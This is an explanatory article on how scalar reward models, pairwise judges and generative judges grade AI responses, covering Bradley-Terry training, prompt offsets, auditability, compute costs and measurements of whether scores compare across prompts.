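# Scalar reward models compared with pairwise and generative judges: comparable scores, audits and missing rationales

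## How a reward model, a pairwise judge and a generative judge reach a verdict

Developers cannot read everything their AI models write, so they leave much of the grading to other models, called graders. A grader takes a prompt (a question or instruction to an AI system) and one or more responses, and returns a verdict on their quality. Developers use these verdicts to train new models, pick the best of several drafts and rank finished systems. If a grader mistakenly rewards answers for being long, a model trained on its verdicts will learn to write long answers.

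A scalar reward model is a language model with its text output layer replaced by one that returns a single number for a prompt and response. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, usually after giving reasons. Pointwise graders judge each response on its own, while pairwise graders compare two responses and name the better one.

An example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helps to distinguish the designs. The team asked two models to explain how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and to give three examples. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, said three times, with small variations, that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA that the team had trained for conversation, wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

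### From text to verdict

A scalar reward model processes one answer at a time. Software joins the question and Vicuna's answer into a single text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer with information from the tokens before it. By the final layer, the hidden state of the last token can carry information about the whole text. An ordinary language model would now multiply this hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token that might come next. A reward model has a much smaller final layer, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. It multiplies the hidden state h by a learned list of weights w of the same length, adds up the products and usually adds a constant b:

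r = w · h + b

Suppose the reward model gives Vicuna's answer a score of 1.8, then scores LLaMA's answer separately with the same network and gives it −0.6. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response, turns this gap of 2.4 into a probability of about 92 percent that people prefer Vicuna's answer. The reward model outputs only the scores, so a reader can't tell whether LLaMA's answer lost points for its repetition or for being short. Each score takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the network. Scoring involves no randomness, so a second run gives the same number, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

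Zheng and colleagues got their own verdict on these answers from a pairwise generative judge, GPT-4 with a fixed prompt template. The template has instructions at the top, followed by the question and both answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The instructions list qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and direct the model to disregard the order, length and names of the answers. GPT-4 has to begin with a short explanation and end with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A program then searches the output for the letter. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the explanation is already part of the input when GPT-4 produces the letter.

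GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer. Its explanation correctly described LLaMA's answer as repetitive, but it also described Vicuna's as accurate, which is not quite right. Vicuna wrote that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push rates down. The verdict is still right because LLaMA's answer was useless. A reader who knows some economics can find the error in GPT-4's explanation, but would have had nothing to check if the only output were a score of 1.8.

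The order of the answers can affect which letter the judge picks, so the judge gets a second prompt with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Assigning the order at random instead takes only one run per pair, and the effect evens out over many comparisons. In 2023, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts after a swap in only 65 percent of cases on pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5. People can hardly tell some of those answers apart either, so consistency should be higher on ordinary pairs.

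A pointwise generative judge writes reasons too, but about one answer. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a model that takes a prompt x and a response y, writes a critique c and then states a score s. They describe it with a product of two probabilities:

p(c, s | x, y) = p(c | x, y) · p(s | x, y, c)

The model first samples a critique based on the prompt and response, then samples a score based on the prompt, response and critique. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so another run may produce a different critique and score. Lambert mentions the common remedy of setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero.

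The scale is usually short. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, so at least some of any sixteen responses must tie. To reduce ties, the team runs the judge several times and adds up each response's marks. Eight runs give totals between 8 and 80, which leaves much more room to separate good answers from slightly better ones.

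Some judges take more steps before giving a score. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for computer-generated images. It writes a list of criteria specific to the image, answers yes or no to each, sums up the answers under broader headings such as visual quality, and then gives a score.

### Two distinctions that often get mixed up

A model can judge one response or two at a time, with or without written reasons, in any combination. PairRM, the comparison model from *LLM-Blender* (2023), takes two responses and returns only a number, whose sign shows which response won. The classic example of a model that takes one response and returns only a number is the reward model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The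 judges described above cover the two combinations with written reasons.

| | Bare number | Written reasons, then a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **One response** | InstructGPT's reward model, from Ouyang and colleagues: a score for each response | IRPM, from Song and colleagues: a critique, then a score |
| **Two responses** | PairRM, from *LLM-Blender*: a number whose sign picks the winner | GPT-4 with the template of Zheng and colleagues: an explanation, then A, B or a tie |

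Changing the prompt can move a generative judge into a different category, even if its weights stay the same. If the prompt template limits GPT-4's answer to the letter of its verdict, GPT-4 still compares two responses but no longer gives reasons.

Some methods fall between the columns. CLoud, which Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek class as "semi-scalar", writes a critique and then uses a separate output layer to compute a number. GenRM, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it, asks a language model a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of the token Yes as the score. *RRC* (2026) tried something similar with a model that reasons in text first, but after reasoning, the model gave its label a probability near 1 almost every time, so responses of similar quality got nearly the same score.

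Much of the literature compares "reward models" with "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). This usually means comparing the top left cell of the table with the bottom right, so both properties change at once. If the judge does better, it is unclear whether the advantage comes from giving reasons or from seeing both answers. Even textbooks conflate the two properties. Lambert introduces generative reward modeling as a prompt with instructions and two completions, although a generative judge can also grade a single completion. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, classifies graders separately by the form of the reward and by pointwise or pairwise scoring.

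The word "pointwise" is also ambiguous. DeepSeek's judge gives each response its own score, so its developers call it pointwise. But it can take several responses in one prompt, and then the score for one may depend on the others. Song and colleagues classify the same judge as pairwise. From here on, "pointwise" applies only when a grader judges each response on its own.

"Pairwise" can also refer to training data. InstructGPT's reward model and IRPM both learned from comparisons but score one response at a time. To train IRPM, its developers sampled a group of critiques and scores for the preferred response and another group for the rejected one, and rewarded the model when scores in the preferred group were higher.

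### Preference data and a short history

Scalar reward models came first. Around 2017, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, a model trains against a grader that predicts human preferences. Within a few years, researchers applied it to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. A reward model learned to predict the log odds that people would prefer a summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the summarizer to score highly.

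Ouyang and colleagues used the same method for general instructions. They hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as independent examples. The team therefore kept all pairs from a prompt together and averaged over them. The method became famous because people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

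Preference pairs now come from many sources. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues launched, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before learning the models' names. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. HelpSteer3-Preference, the dataset behind IRPM, has more than 40,000 comparisons and also records whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. Song and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and the longest texts, keeping about 21,000 comparisons. Language models also supply labels. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the first reward model to use them learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from people's.

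*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such datasets record which response won but not why, so a reward model has to infer the criteria and may settle on a shortcut such as length. A developer who wants different criteria typically has to collect new pairs and retrain the model. Contractors also compare only answers to the same prompt, so they don't judge whether a poem about a goldfish is better than an explanation of bond purchases.

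Generative judges became popular in 2023, partly because human labels are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. At first developers prompted general-purpose chat models to act as judges. Since then they have increasingly trained models specifically to judge, such as DeepSeek's judge in 2025 and IRPM in 2026.

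### What graders are for

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates responses. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Scores therefore need to be comparable between responses to the same prompt, but much less so across prompts. A pairwise judge is harder to use because the algorithm needs a number for each response. The judge can compare the sampled responses in pairs, and each response's share of wins can serve as its score.

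Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest scorer.

Graders also filter training data. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses, keep the best and train a model to imitate them. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. If the developer keeps the top response to each prompt, the five winners score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the developer instead keeps the five highest scores in the whole pool, a second response to the third prompt, scored 0.7, replaces the fifth prompt's winner, scored 0.6. This makes sense only if a 0.7 on the third prompt indicates a better response than a 0.6 on the fifth.

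Finally, graders score benchmark answers. MT-Bench, the test for which Zheng and colleagues wrote their template, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to math, and the judge's verdicts produce a ranking of chatbots. Benchmark scores are often the published result, and readers compare them across models and sometimes across papers.

### What a comparison costs

Pointwise grading of n responses takes n calls to the grader. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n − 1) if each pair is judged in both orders. This roughly quadratic growth is a main reason Song and colleagues trained IRPM to score responses one at a time.

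| Method | Calls for n responses | Calls for 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response on its own | n | 16 |
| Compare all pairs in one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | n(n − 1) | 240 |
| Keep a running winner, one order | n − 1 | 15 |

With 1,000 prompts in a training step and 16 responses to each, scoring every response takes 16,000 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240,000. The running-winner method in the last row, used by *LLM-Blender*, reduces the number of comparisons by comparing two responses, keeping the better, comparing it with the next, and so on. This finds a best response but not a full ranking. Merge sort can produce a full ranking of 16 responses in at most 49 comparisons, but it relies on consistent verdicts. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking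 Prompting* (2023) notes that nothing guarantees this for a language model's verdicts, though sorting worked well in its experiments. Another shortcut is to compare every response with one reference response, but Song and colleagues object that nobody has quantified how much accuracy this loses.

The three kinds of judge also differ in how much compute they need. A scalar reward model needs one pass through the network. A generative judge that writes a 300-token critique needs about 300 further sequential steps, and a pairwise judge must first process two responses. Repeated runs multiply the compute, since eight votes on each of 16 responses take 128 calls. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek admit that generative judges are far less efficient than scalar reward models of the same size, which limits their use in large training runs, though running the votes in parallel reduces the waiting time.

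### Comparability, reproducibility and auditability

Cost aside, three properties matter for the choice between graders.

Comparability means that equal scores indicate equal quality on different prompts or from different scorers. Filtering pooled data requires it, but best-of-n does not, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. Song and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, for scores that stay comparable across sets of candidates. A grader that processes each response alone automatically meets a basic part of that requirement, since the other candidates cannot affect the score, but a 7 for a poem and a 7 for a tax explanation may still stand for different levels of quality. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise win rates are also limited in comparability, because they depend on a response's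 opponents.

A scorer is reproducible if it gives the same verdict each time it receives the same input. A closely related test swaps the order of the two answers and checks whether the judge still prefers the same one. The swapped prompt is technically a new input, but the comparison is the same. Neither test measures accuracy, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass both.

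A scorer is auditable if someone other than its builder can find out what it rewards and why it gave a particular verdict. The "why" is harder to find with a scalar reward model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that a single number can hide which criterion drove a judgment and so make debugging difficult. A generative judge writes reasons for its verdict, called a rationale. The rationale explains the verdict only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are ones that produced the verdict. GPT-4 praised Vicuna's answer as accurate, but it might just as easily have chosen that answer for its length.

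An auditor can investigate what a scorer rewards even if the scorer gives no rationale. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs in which the better response is known. It alters the texts in ten ways, adding noise to the user's input or changing the style of the responses, and tests statistically whether the reward model's confidence in the better response falls. The method requires many scores before and after each change, which a scalar reward model can produce with little compute.

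## What preference training does and does not fix about a score

Whether two scores are comparable depends first on how the scorer was trained. Most scalar reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. This training determines the difference between the two scores but not their overall level.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

In its original form, the Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength p, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert writes each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, this gives

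P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what this formula assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the formula gives the share of annotators who pick y₁. An annotator who is generous to everything adds the same amount to both responses, so the generosity cancels.

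To train the model, the developer takes each pair in the dataset, with y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, and computes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if the rejected response scores one point higher, it rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

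### Adding an offset

Now add an amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. This prompt offset can be different for every prompt, but all responses to one prompt get the same amount. With the new scores r′, the difference inside the loss becomes

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻)
= [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)]
= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The offset cancels, so the loss on every pair is unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of groups of reward models, describes the Bradley-Terry model as "underdetermined" for this reason. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the offset also cancels in rankings of any length, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by the same factor. The contractors who ranked up to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT therefore gave no information about offsets.

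Take two prompts with two responses each, and add 3 to both scores for prompt B:

| Response | Original score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt A, second | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B, first | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Prompt B, second | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In both columns, the first response to each prompt wins with probability σ(1), or about 0.73, and each pair has a loss of 0.31. No number of comparisons within a prompt could show which column is right. But the choice of column matters if a developer keeps the top half of the pool as training data. The original scores select the winner from each prompt, while the new scores select both responses to prompt B and leave out the winner from prompt A.

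### Which uses survive an offset

Choosing between responses to one prompt, as in best-of-n, is safe because adding the same number to every candidate leaves their order alone.

Comparing two policies by their average scores is also safe if both answer the same prompts. Suppose one policy wrote the two winners in the example and another wrote the two losers. Their averages are 1.75 and 0.75 with the original scores, and 3.25 and 2.25 with the offset. Both rise by the average offset, so the first policy still leads by 1 point. If the policies answer different prompts, the offset can reverse their ranking. With the original scores, a policy that wrote both responses to prompt A would average 1.5 and beat one that wrote both responses to prompt B, which would average 1.0. With the offset, the prompt B policy would average 4.0 and win, because the prompt A policy would still average 1.5.

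GRPO removes the offset when it subtracts the group's average:

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [average of r for prompt x + c(x)] = r(x, y) − average of r for prompt x

Prompt B's responses end up at +0.5 and −0.5 in both columns. Some versions of GRPO then divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which an offset doesn't change either.

Even without this subtraction, an offset does not change the policy that training is aiming for. RLHF usually maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to

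π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies this expression by exp(c(x) / β) for every response to the prompt, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof of this result too.

The offset changes the results of filtering across prompts, as the example showed, and of applying a fixed threshold. A rule that accepts every response scoring above 1.2 accepts two responses with the original scores and three with the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) give much the same list of safe and unsafe uses in *Poolwise*. They also set a cutoff that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of a dataset, then applied it to a different dataset, where it kept 46 to 60 percent for five of six reward models. Better responses in the second dataset could account for part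 of the increase.

Developers sometimes score responses with several reward models and take the lowest score, to guard against one model's mistakes. Suppose one model gives two responses to the same prompt 2.0 and 1.0, and another gives them 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest scores are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second response wins. If the other model's scores for this prompt were all 3 points higher, the lowest scores would be 2.0 and 1.0, and the first response would win. So an offset in one model's scores can reverse even a choice between responses to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* raises this problem for minimums and medians. Averaging avoids it, because the offset adds the same amount to each response's average.

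The other case is a fixed reference point. *KTO* (2024) presents a training method modelled on how people weigh gains against losses. It includes a theorem showing that an offset leaves the preferences and the best policy unchanged, but changes each response's value relative to the reference point. If the reference point is 1, prompt B's second response is a loss at a score of 0.5 and a gain at 3.5.

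Scores from different reward models also can't be compared directly, even on the same prompt, because each model has its own scale. For this reason, when Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for social bias in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, they compared how often each model preferred one response to another, not the sizes of the score gaps.

### Why a real network does not choose its offsets freely

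Each prompt's scores can shift by a different offset without changing the loss, but a network has to compute every score from the text with one shared set of weights. The constant b in the final layer's formula, w · h + b, cancels in every comparison, so the loss gives no signal about it. This is harmless for filtering because b is the same for all prompts. To raise only prompt B's scores by 3, the network would have to change the hidden states of both B responses without changing those of the A responses. This change would not lower the loss, but the loss also does not correct an offset that arises as a side effect of learning something else.

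Reward models are usable because they share weights across prompts and responses. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where more than 1.7 million comparisons among about 130 chatbots provided enough data to rate each one separately. In a typical preference dataset, a response appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that appear in none. It therefore has to learn which features of a text go with a high score, and many of those features occur under all kinds of prompts.

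*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that the average score a model's responses will get on a prompt is partly predictable from the prompt alone. The paper calls this "somewhat surprising", since each prompt's scores could have had an arbitrary offset, and suggests two explanations. First, preference datasets usually have many prompts with few responses each, so a network may generalize better with one scale than with a separate scale for every prompt. Second, some responses, such as refusals, may lose on almost any prompt. If the network learns to give refusals a common low score across prompts, it can score other responses relative to that.

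The second explanation resembles chess ratings. Two clubs can't compare ratings if their members never play each other, but a few players who visit both clubs connect the scales. Refusals could connect the scales of different prompts in the same way. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a reason to doubt a common scale, which is that some prompts are inherently harder to judge than others. It compares using one Bradley-Terry scale for all prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

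A predictable offset can still be wrong. A network might learn to give lower scores to all responses to long prompts, and the preference loss would not penalize this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores from 10 of 17 reward models fell more on longer prompts than human ratings did.

Developers can also deal with the offset directly. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the pair's summed scores:

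η · [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

The penalty pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. In the example, the scores for prompts A and B would both move to 0.5 and −0.5. The offsets are no longer arbitrary, so taking the lowest score from several models makes sense again. The penalty may harm filtering, because it pulls the scores of two excellent responses to one prompt and two terrible responses to another towards the same average.

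A better fix for filtering is to compare responses to different prompts. Suppose annotators prefer A's winner to B's winner. The loss on that pair is 0.47 with the original scores and 2.58 with the offset, so training now discourages the offset. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, but comparing across prompts is difficult in practice because annotators would have to judge between answers to unrelated questions.

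### Regression on human ratings

The alternative is to ask people for a number. If an annotator gives a response a rating h, say from 0 to 4, the developer can train the reward model to predict it:

loss = [r(x, y) − h]²

Suppose raters give prompt A's responses 3 and 2, and prompt B's responses 2 and 1. A model that returns these scores has a squared-error loss of zero. If it adds 3 to both B scores, the loss on each becomes 9, even though the order of B's responses and the gap between them are still right.

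Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss for one prompt into two parts. The first measures errors in the differences between responses, and the second is the squared gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating. An offset affects only the second part. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with and without the second part and had each model select the top 30 percent of responses from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts. People had rated the full-loss model's selection 0.12 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale. However, the model trained without the second part picked the preferred response to a given prompt slightly more often, 76.1 percent of the time against 75.3.

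A second comparison, on another dataset, tested regression against Bradley-Terry training. Regression's selection from the pool was 0.18 points better, but its advantage in picking the best of four responses to each prompt was only 0.02, well within the margin of error. This is roughly what the algebra predicts. The comparison is less clean than the first because the regression model was trained on the ratings themselves, while the Bradley-Terry model was trained only on which response won.

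Regression fits the score to a labelled scale, so inconsistencies in how raters use the scale can carry over into the score. Suppose a strict rater labels every response to prompt B one point lower than most others would. A model that fits these labels perfectly reproduces the strictness as an offset for prompt B. In a pairwise comparison, the strictness would have cancelled because it applies equally to both responses. Splitting each prompt's responses among several raters helps, but differences between raters can then distort the order of those responses. Squared error also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which raters may not intend.

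HelpSteer, the dataset in the first experiment, has one rater per response, so we cannot measure from it how much its raters disagree. Its successor, HelpSteer2, has at least three raters per response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.48, 0.62 or 0.78, depending on the method, where 1 means that ratings contain no noise.

The two datasets also differ in how much helpfulness ratings vary between prompts. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation lies between prompts, while in HelpSteer2 it is close to zero. The responses, the raters and the rating procedure all changed between the datasets, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate their effects. The prompts in HelpSteer2 may really get equally good responses on average, or its raters may have judged each response relative to the other one they saw. In the second case, a 3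 means something different in the two datasets, and a regression model would learn either scale without revealing the difference.

Coarser labels are easier for raters to give. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that outputs a probability for each of several ratings. Some of its training pairs have labels of good, normal or bad, and training moves the model's probability into the matching part of the scale. The rest can be ordinary preferences. Adding the labels changed average accuracy on standard benchmarks by less than one percentage point in either direction. These benchmarks mostly compare responses to the same prompt, so they are a poor test of whether "good" now means the same thing across prompts. Raters also still have to agree on the threshold for "good".

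### Must scalar rewards fail in theory?

Some researchers think scalar rewards have a more fundamental problem than offsets. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey research on rubrics, which are written lists of (often weighted) criteria for checking a response. They conclude from two theorems that scalar rewards "fail in practice precisely because they must fail in theory".

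The first comes from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024). *CARMO* considers a grader that uses a finite list of criteria, each of which assigns a number to every prompt and response, and adds up these numbers with fixed weights. The theorem states that for any such list, some "true reward" has zero correlation with every weighted sum, so the grader predicts that reward no better than guessing its average every time. The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of functions. If there are enough different prompts and responses, a finite number of criteria can't cover all directions, and any uncovered direction provides the reward.

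Suppose the criteria are length and bullet points, and answers are equally likely to be long or short, with or without bullets in each case. People want bullets in long answers and plain prose in short ones, so the true reward is +1 for those two kinds and −1 for the other two. The average reward is then zero for long answers, short answers, answers with bullets and answers without. Adding points for length to points for bullets therefore can't predict the reward at all, but a grader that considers the two features together can predict it perfectly.

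The theorem is therefore about adding up a fixed list of criteria, which is closer to what a simple rubric does than to what a scalar reward model does. The last layer of a reward model does compute a weighted sum, but training also changes the layers below, so the hidden state can come to represent combinations such as "long with bullets". Gupta and colleagues call the result "Failure of a Fixed Finite Rubric". They write that their theorems give insight into failure modes and are not meant to refute how such graders perform in complex real settings. In a later section of their survey, Chen and colleagues cite the result as a fundamental limit on fixed rubrics, and add that the chance of a fixed rubric staying aligned approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The theorem contains no such probability, and it shows that a bad case exists without showing that human preferences resemble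 it.

Gupta and colleagues propose having a language model write new criteria for each prompt. This may well work better, but the theorem can't establish that, and they state their claim that it escapes the problem as an informal conjecture. Their method also produces a single number, the weighted sum of a response's scores on each criterion. Once the language model and its settings are fixed, that number can be treated as a list with one criterion, and the theorem guarantees that there is a reward this list misses completely. The same is true of any grader that gives each response a number.

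The second theorem, from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that when a policy is trained on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, mistakes about the best responses do the most damage. This is because the formula for the best policy multiplies each response's weight by exp(r / β). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, this factor is about 148 times as large for the top response as for the bottom one. In the paper's calculations, a stand-in that ranked the top 10 percent of responses correctly and misgraded the rest still trained a nearly optimal policy, provided the policy could move far enough from its starting point.

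The theorem only describes what happens if a grader misjudges the best responses, and it applies to every kind of grader, although Chen and colleagues present it as proof that scalar reward models can't reliably tell excellent responses from merely good ones. The rubric reward that Zhang and colleagues use is also one number, the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. They warn that excellent and merely great responses "can easily end up in a tie" under a rubric. With three equally weighted criteria, for example, only four scores are possible. A rubric records which criteria a response met, which helps a person looking for errors, but the policy in their setup trains on the total.

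*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a more serious objection to scores learned from pairs. It proves that if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer sampled. Suppose people prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 1 to response 3, each with probability 0.73. The first two preferences imply gaps of 1 point each, so response 1 should lead response 3 by 2 points and win with probability 0.88. But the third preference implies a lead of only 1 point. The fitted lead will be close to 2 if response 2 is common in the data and close to 1 if it is rare. A pairwise judge can avoid this conflict by giving each pair its own probability. It can even represent a cycle in which response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1. This advantage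 comes from taking both responses as input and doesn't require the judge to write out reasons.

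## Measurements of whether scores can be compared across prompts

The mathematics of preference training doesn't limit prompt offsets, so only measurement can show how large they are in trained networks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested 21 graders, of which 15 are scalar reward models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They concentrated on six of these reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. Another five graders, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, are language models that returned a rating digit without reasons. The test responses came mainly from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, where people had rated helpfulness from 0 to 4.

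### How much of the variation lies between prompts

The basic statistic is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. In the earlier example, prompt A's responses scored 2.0 and 1.0 and prompt B's scored 1.5 and 0.5. The averages are close, so only 20 percent of the variance lies between prompts. Adding 3 to both of prompt B's scores raises the share to 86 percent, although every comparison within a prompt stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used an estimate that corrects for chance differences between small groups, so it can fall slightly below zero.

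| Source of scores | Share between prompts, HelpSteer2 | Share between prompts, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Six main scalar reward models | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Three open language models as judges | 0.32 to 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Some prompts get better answers than others, and a perfect grader's scores would reflect that, so a high share is not in itself an error. But all these graders' scores vary more between prompts than the human ratings do, and the generative judges are no closer to the human figure than the scalar reward models are.

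Noise in the ratings explains some of the gap. A rater's mistake changes one response's rating but not the others for that prompt, so noise adds variance within prompts and lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the HelpSteer figure from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rater is. At the upper end, people would be about level with the graders. The correction can't close the gap on HelpSteer2, where the human share is about zero. However, that zero may reflect the rating procedure and not the quality of the responses, so HelpSteer2 isn't a clean standard for comparison either.

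The training method also affects these shares. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter model several times on HelpSteer2 pairs, either with regression on the ratings or with the Bradley-Terry loss. On HelpSteer, the regression models had shares of 0.42 to 0.48, and the Bradley-Terry models had shares of 0.60 to 0.76. One would expect this difference if regression penalizes offsets and the Bradley-Terry loss ignores them.

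### Controls for length and prompt text

Response length accounts for very little of the clustering, even though reward models often favour long answers and some prompts call for longer answers than others. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the part of each score that response length predicts, the HelpSteer2 shares of the six main models fell by at most 0.05. Removing the part predicted by a richer set of text features lowered them by at most 0.10. The number of turns in the conversation matters more. On prompts with a single user message, the shares were 0.28 to 0.45, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 on all prompts.

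The next control replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The reward models no longer received the question each response answered, yet 44 to 59 percent of the variance in scores was still between the original prompts. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, a format and often a level of difficulty, and these features evidently affect the score even without the question.

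The models do use the prompt. Pairing a response with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. For some models, the fixed instruction produced clustering of similar size but in a different pattern. The correlation between prompt averages under the fixed instruction and the original averages was only 0.13 for one model, but 0.81 for another. On HelpSteer, the six models' prompt averages normally correlate with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so nearly all the useful information about which prompts got good answers depends on having the real prompt as input.

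As a further control, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same polite non-answer under every HelpSteer2 prompt, which comes close to measuring the offset directly. If a model simply added a fixed amount for each prompt, the non-answer should score high on the prompts where real responses score high. Its scores correlated with the average scores of the real responses at between −0.30 and 0.40. So, for most of these models at least, the prompt-level part of a score is not a fixed amount set by the prompt alone. However, a non-answer is an unusual input, and the models may score it differently from a real attempt.

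### Subtracting the average of reference responses

If score differences between prompts are mostly arbitrary, removing them should help a developer who filters a pool of responses. To test this, the team used two small language models to generate twelve new responses to each HelpSteer prompt. Each reward model scored these reference responses, and the team subtracted their average score from the model's scores for the four original responses to the same prompt. This procedure, called centring, keeps the order of responses to each prompt and exactly cancels any offset they share.

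Centring made the selection worse for all six models. The top 30 percent of responses by raw score had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Centring lowered that average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drops for the two Claude judges were 0.10 and 0.22 points.

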